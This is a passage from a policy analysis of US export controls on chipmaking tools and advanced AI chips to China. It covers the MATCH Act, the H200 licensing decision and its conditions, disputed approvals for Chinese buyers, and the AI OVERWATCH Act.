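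Chinese companies bought 90 of these machines in 2024, about 70% of ASML's worldwide total, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire took the figures from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation of toolmakers' sales by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

Some of the sales were legal because the buyers said they would make older chips. Ball said the Dutch government allowed certain Chinese firms to buy one model, the NXT:1980i, on those terms, and that the firms then stockpiled the machines or moved them to more advanced production lines. Checking is difficult because inspections need approval from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and officials supervise them, according to a letter from US lawmakers described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*.

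McGuire's statement sets out how the rules differed in November 2025:

| What a company wants to supply | US rules | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools to any factory in China | Blocked for a list of tools | Similar list; some DUV machines allowed |
| Less advanced tools to China's advanced chip factories | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
| Maintenance at those factories | Americans may not provide it | Mostly allowed |
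| Components to Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most major toolmakers | Allowed, unless specially designed for a restricted tool |

McGuire thought China probably could not keep the DUV machines it already owns running without maintenance help from ASML. With that help, he thought, it could maintain its existing 7-nanometer production for the foreseeable future. Banning only new sales would therefore leave that production in place.

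Imported components help China replace foreign machines with its own. Chinese toolmakers can often design a machine to accept parts from several suppliers, so when the United States blocks an American part, they can switch to a Japanese one. Ball said American and allied companies could even sell China some components of EUV machines.

### What the November witnesses wanted

Ball's main complaint was that the United States gets "the worst of both worlds" because American toolmakers lose sales to China while Dutch and Japanese competitors supply similar machines, so China's progress continues. McGuire's figures partly support this. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American firms could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

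But Ball overstated the US rules when he said they largely forbid American companies to export their tools to Chinese firms. American companies had lost some important Chinese customers, but according to McGuire, the three leading US toolmakers still sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024. ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold about $17 billion.

Ball wanted the government to keep negotiating with its allies and, if that failed soon, to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to their machines. McGuire asked for much broader limits. The rule's 2024 extension exempted 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. McGuire wanted to suspend the exemptions until each country matched US controls.

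McGuire also proposed blocking sales anywhere in China of all DUV lithography machines and of every tool that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the size all advanced chip factories use. A countrywide rule is easier to enforce than a list of companies because officials do not have to work out which factory a machine is really for. The ban would also affect many ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which factories also make with 300-millimeter tools. McGuire wanted to slow China's growth in those chips too, citing a forecast that its share of world production would rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. Ball raised the same concern about ordinary chips but left the decision to the subcommittee.

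Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, was more cautious. He told members to define a loophole precisely before closing it, and to choose measures that would work without unduly harming American industry. He said the government should control whatever poses a national security concern and leave everything else alone, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing. By that standard, a ban on tools for ordinary chips would need a national security justification separate from the one about AI.

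Wolf also doubted that BIS had the staff to run a more complicated system. Answering Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, he linked its staffing gaps to layoffs and restructuring across the government and recommended hiring technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience (Medill on the Hill, *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking*, 2025). This strengthens McGuire's case for simple country-wide rules, although BIS would also have to enforce those rules against companies in allied countries.

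### The MATCH Act

Much of McGuire's program is in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced in early April 2026. The committee advanced it on April 22.

The MATCH Act would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States imposed its own through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The US House of Representatives' draft (*MATCH Act*, 2026) would also require the administration to seek allied limits on servicing machines at covered Chinese factories, with officials denying license applications. Lawmakers later dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which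 carve circuits at very low temperatures.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that if ASML kept servicing machines in violation of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington could in theory fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American suppliers. McGuire argued that the rule already works, noting that US toolmakers had slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after the 2024 extension. Their response is weak evidence of how Dutch or Japanese companies would respond, especially if their governments told them to resist.

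Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defense bill. Baumgartner offered a version in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), and in July the Senate's package of amendments was expected to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The bill had not become law by early December.

The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act throughout the autumn. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, and on December 4 Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to US lawmakers (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

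### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

The Dutch objection is partly about sovereignty and money, since China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year. But Dutch members of parliament also argue that the bill would undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML says a forced cutoff would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

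The argument is that a Chinese factory that can buy ASML's machines has little reason to risk its production on unproven domestic ones. A ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers who cannot buy elsewhere, and those customers pay for research and report problems on the factory floor. American and allied companies lose revenue that would have funded their own research. The industry association SEMI (2020) warned in August 2020 that new US controls would "ultimately undermine U.S. national security interests" by harming the American chip industry. Jensen Huang made a similar case about AI chips in May 2025, saying that the controls had given Chinese companies more determination and government support.

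There is evidence for this. According to McGuire, Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their market share between 2020 and 2023. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

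Supporters of controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the main controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the next year. Chinese toolmakers also started from a low base, and even in 2023 they had only 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world market. McGuire estimated that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometer chips, which first went on sale in 2004. China's most advanced chipmaking had also slipped from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three.

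McGuire also cited ASML's chief executive, who said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching ASML's most advanced machines. The Reuters report makes that estimate seem less reliable, though a prototype is still far from a machine that can run all day in a factory.

Selling the tools speeds up China's chip industry too, and more directly. Huawei makes its AI chips on machines that ASML sold to China. Banning the sale and servicing of those machines would reduce China's chip production in the next few years but give it more reason to develop its own machines for the 2030s. This tradeoff appeals to people who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive, and much less to those who expect the competition to last decades.

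The current mix of rules is hard to defend on either view. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools help Huawei make chips for them.

Congress still has no regular official assessment of whether the controls do more good than harm. Wolf (2023), in *Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf*, asked the Senate Banking Committee to fund a Commerce Department office that would study which controls work and which are counterproductive. One bill the House committee advanced alongside the MATCH Act would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how effective the chip controls on China are.

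## Should the US sell advanced AI chips to China?

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has roughly the same peak speed as the H100, which BIS had kept out of China since 2022, but more memory. It is more than six times as fast as the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia still could not sell its Blackwell chips to China.

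### The price and the conditions

BIS put the decision into effect with a rule in January 2026. Until then it had reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800. The figure for AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, is about 20,900, just under the limit.

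The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must have enough supply of the chip, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from them.
- The total processing power of that product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to US customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the chips may not go to military users.

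The last condition is the hardest to enforce because inspections in China need Beijing's approval. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the Commerce officials who wrote such terms had made "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough."

The government needed an unusual arrangement to collect its 25% share, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia therefore had to bring its H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States and pay a 25% import tariff before sending them on to China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

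### Would a refusal help Huawei?

None of the three witnesses at the January 14 hearing supported the sales. The main advocates of the sales, Nvidia and the White House, made their case elsewhere. Jensen Huang has argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). On this view, Chinese companies that can't buy AI chips from Nvidia will buy them from Huawei, which will use the revenue to improve its products and eventually compete with Nvidia around the world.

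In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) rejected the related claim that China is so close behind that withholding chips achieves nothing, calling it the first of three "myths." Huang had said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI." In response, Pottinger cited statements Chinese developers made at a conference four days before the hearing. Lin Junyang of Alibaba saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said production capacity was the main bottleneck.

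These developers' remarks fit the other evidence of a compute shortage, though they may have wanted more government support or easier access to foreign chips. Yao's point also weakens Huang's argument, because if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, losing some customers to Nvidia would not reduce its sales much. Finer likewise told the committee that China's chipmakers could not meet domestic demand.

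Pottinger's claim about China's chip subsidies was less well supported. He testified that China had "set aside" nearly $70 billion in December 2025 and had spent an estimated $145 billion since 2014. Together these are about four times the $52.7 billion that Congress appropriated in the CHIPS Act, as he said. But Bloomberg had described the new package as under consideration and worth between $28 billion and $70 billion. If it were $28 billion, the total would be closer to three times the CHIPS Act amount.

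### Would sales keep China on American software?

Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting code and finding new bugs, which gives developers a reason to keep buying from Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

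This was the second myth Pottinger described. He quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that the purpose of importing technology "is to catch up better." Pottinger called the association's view authoritative because its charter upholds Xi Jinping Thought. That is a weak reason, since such language is routine in Chinese institutions. The association also represents the companies that would lose business to Nvidia.

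Beijing's behavior later in the year was better evidence. It restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips after its trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that CUDA does create dependence. But Beijing can keep that dependence from growing by limiting imports, which can also give Huawei a protected market whether or not Washington allows sales.

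### Who gains and who loses from the sales?

Supporters also say that Chinese revenue pays for American research. In April 2026 Huang said that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News. He had valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Cass, the chief economist of the think tank American Compass, replied that the chip companies were already among the most profitable in the world and that investors were eager to give them more money. The sales so far support that reply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, a small sum for a company that took in about $216 billion in its previous fiscal year. The government's 25% share of those sales would be about $600 million.

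Cass's main argument, quoted from the administration's AI Action Plan, was that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. In support, Cass argued that sending chips to China would help Chinese developers and hold back American ones because supply was limited. Nvidia had described itself as sold out, and its suppliers were short of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins memory to processors, which chips made for China also use. Cass also cited an estimate that the controls had helped give the United States five times China's total computing capacity.

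Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales would not affect its ability to supply American customers, and the January rule requires exporters to certify something similar. Nvidia's claim is plausible for finished H200s, which many American buyers had passed over for Blackwell, but less so for memory and packaging, which suppliers can use for newer chips. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, which would mean that scarce components had gone into unused chips.

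Huang accepts part of Cass's premise. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. They still disagree about whether selling older chips to China is harmless once American buyers have newer ones.

Pottinger listed military uses for the H200, from nuclear weapons to cyber warfare and biowarfare. His written statement gave no example of the Chinese military using an Nvidia chip for any of them. Huang argued in 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. But armed forces can buy AI models and services from civilian companies that own the chips. Cass dismissed the idea that the buyers were "just innocent social media companies" beyond the Communist Party's control. The January rule's ban on military users is meant to address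 this risk, but it depends on buyers being honest about their own customers.

The third idea Pottinger called a myth was that the United States had already lost. This is more an attitude than a factual claim, and Pottinger used it to introduce his proposals to reverse the H200 decision, close the gaps in controls on remote access, and bring Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking tools up to the American standard.

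### Should chip controls be part of trade talks?

Finer objected both to the sales and to how the administration was making decisions about controls. Finer said that as the United States tightened its technology restrictions, Chinese officials made them a top grievance, alongside Taiwan, and tried to link them to trade disputes. The Biden administration refused to negotiate over the restrictions. Finer urged the committee to reject Chinese efforts to win concessions on technology restrictions in the current trade negotiations.

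The Trump administration had already linked export controls to trade talks with China. Lutnick said in July 2025 that it had included renewed H20 sales in its deal with China over rare-earth magnets. That September, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, which would have closed a large gap in the list. In November, it suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce in which China paused new controls on rare earths.

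American manufacturers need China's critical minerals, so refusing to negotiate would have had a downside too. Finer partly recognized this in his statement when he asked Congress to reduce dependence on those minerals. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and until they open, Beijing can keep threatening the supply.

Members of both parties have complained that additions of Chinese companies to the Entity List stalled during the talks. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the administration told BIS to avoid tough new measures against China while it sought a deal. Kessler has defended the bureau's record mainly by citing larger penalties, criminal cases and a request for more investigators. That does not fully answer the complaint, because penalties for past sales do not restrict future ones the way a listing does.

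### How many chips did the government approve?

For most of 2026, officials told Congress that few or no H200 chips had been shipped to China. David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, said in February that none had been sold as far as he knew. In May, Reuters reported that the government had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip but that no chips had been delivered. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but the number was trivial.

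On November 19 Mast released licensing records under the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total, which is about 26% of the number requested. The total covers December 2025 to May 2026 and includes both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

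The records do not contradict Kessler's testimony. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that they are labeled "Approved, not shipped." After BIS approves a license, the seller still has to make and test the chips, the buyer has to accept the conditions, and Beijing has to let the chips in. But BIS had issued all of these approvals by the time Kessler testified, so a member who asked only about shipments could have learned little about how many chips the US government was willing to let China have.

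His description was also soon out of date. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that began less than two weeks after the July hearing. That is roughly 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of the approved total, at the price of about $27,000 each that Reuters had reported for Chinese customers. Reuters also reported that several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

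The 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another period or not recorded them yet, or the estimate may be too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip can count as exported to China without reaching a mainland data center.

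The approvals covered more than four times the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler had said Huawei could make in 2025, and nearly three times the 300,000 implied by Bloomberg's reporting. An H200 is also about a quarter faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C on published peak speeds, so delivering every approved chip would have given China several times the computing power of Huawei's 2025 output. Nvidia appears to have sold roughly 89,000 of the approved chips in the autumn quarter, less than half the number Kessler had said Huawei could make in 2025.

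### The disputed buyers

The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to China's military. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former official who testified in November 2025, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips had gone to such companies. The four companies did account for 31% of the approved chips, but McGuire described the chips as "shipped", and the records show only approvals.

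McGuire also questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Those approvals are easier to defend than the one for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025. The list does not itself prohibit exports, but it is an obvious warning for an agency that is supposed to keep chips from military users.

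Commerce replied that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes," and AMD said it complies with US export laws. None of these replies explains why the four companies passed the review.

By the time Mast published the records, Nvidia had stopped the sales. Colette Kress, who was running the company after Huang's brief resignation, told investors on November 17 that it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing policy has not changed.

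### Who edited the conditions?

Two weeks later Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told the committee how Chinese companies had commented on the terms of the sales. According to the committee majority's summary, Kessler sent Teter proposed national security conditions around early 2026. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and the companies sent back edits. He combined their views into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with officials from several US agencies.

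The majority claimed in a headline that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. The text below it supports only the narrower claim that the companies proposed changes and Nvidia passed them on. It does not identify any change the government adopted. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, and a Chinese buyer would know whether it could meet a reporting requirement. But these buyers were the companies the conditions were meant to restrain, and Nvidia, which wanted the deal to go through, spoke for them in a private meeting with the government. American critics of the sales had no similar chance to respond.

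Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens for H200 sales. Press reports have described the two as possible smuggling fronts. Asked about this, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. It matters under the January rule because BIS licenses chips to a named buyer partly to keep them from the Chinese military, and a chip could move from an approved company to a military laboratory without crossing a border.

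Teter also gave testimony that favored Nvidia, saying the company had refused requests to join military-related work, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia General Counsel Says Chipmaker Refused Military-Project Requests* (2026). The two House committees released the 183-page transcript on December 7, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview* (2026), so readers no longer have to rely on the majority's selections from it.

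### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast responded to the H200 decision with the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that borrows from the law on arms sales. BIS would have to notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced AI chips to China or other countries of concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would then have 30 days to review the sale, and Congress could block it by passing a joint resolution. Cass endorsed the bill at the January hearing because it would make officials explain their reasons and answer for them. A week later, on January 21, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2.

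Blocking a sale would be difficult because the president can veto a joint resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them. The notification requirement might matter more. With it, the committee would have learned of the chip approvals as BIS prepared them. Instead, the committee published them up to 11 months later.

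David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill before the vote and endorsed a social media post that called it an attempt to take authority away from Trump. That accusation has a real constitutional argument behind it, since presidents want freedom to bargain with foreign governments and a public fight over each license would limit that freedom. But Congress gave the president this power over exports and can attach conditions to it. Industry's allies have objected on economic grounds. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to leave chip controls out of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

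Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). According to Faisal, the measure that congressional leaders agreed to include this month would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The government could still license the older H200 case by case. The measure would therefore stop Trump from going further, but it would not reverse the decision that the January witnesses opposed.

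The bill had not passed by December 7. That day, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to act on the bill, which he now calls "SI Overwatch." Banks said over 60% of Americans oppose sending China the highest-end chips. In the survey he cited, 57% favored strictly limiting such sales and 36% opposed it. The higher figure, 64%, was the share who wanted chip trade policy to prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage over letting American companies sell abroad.
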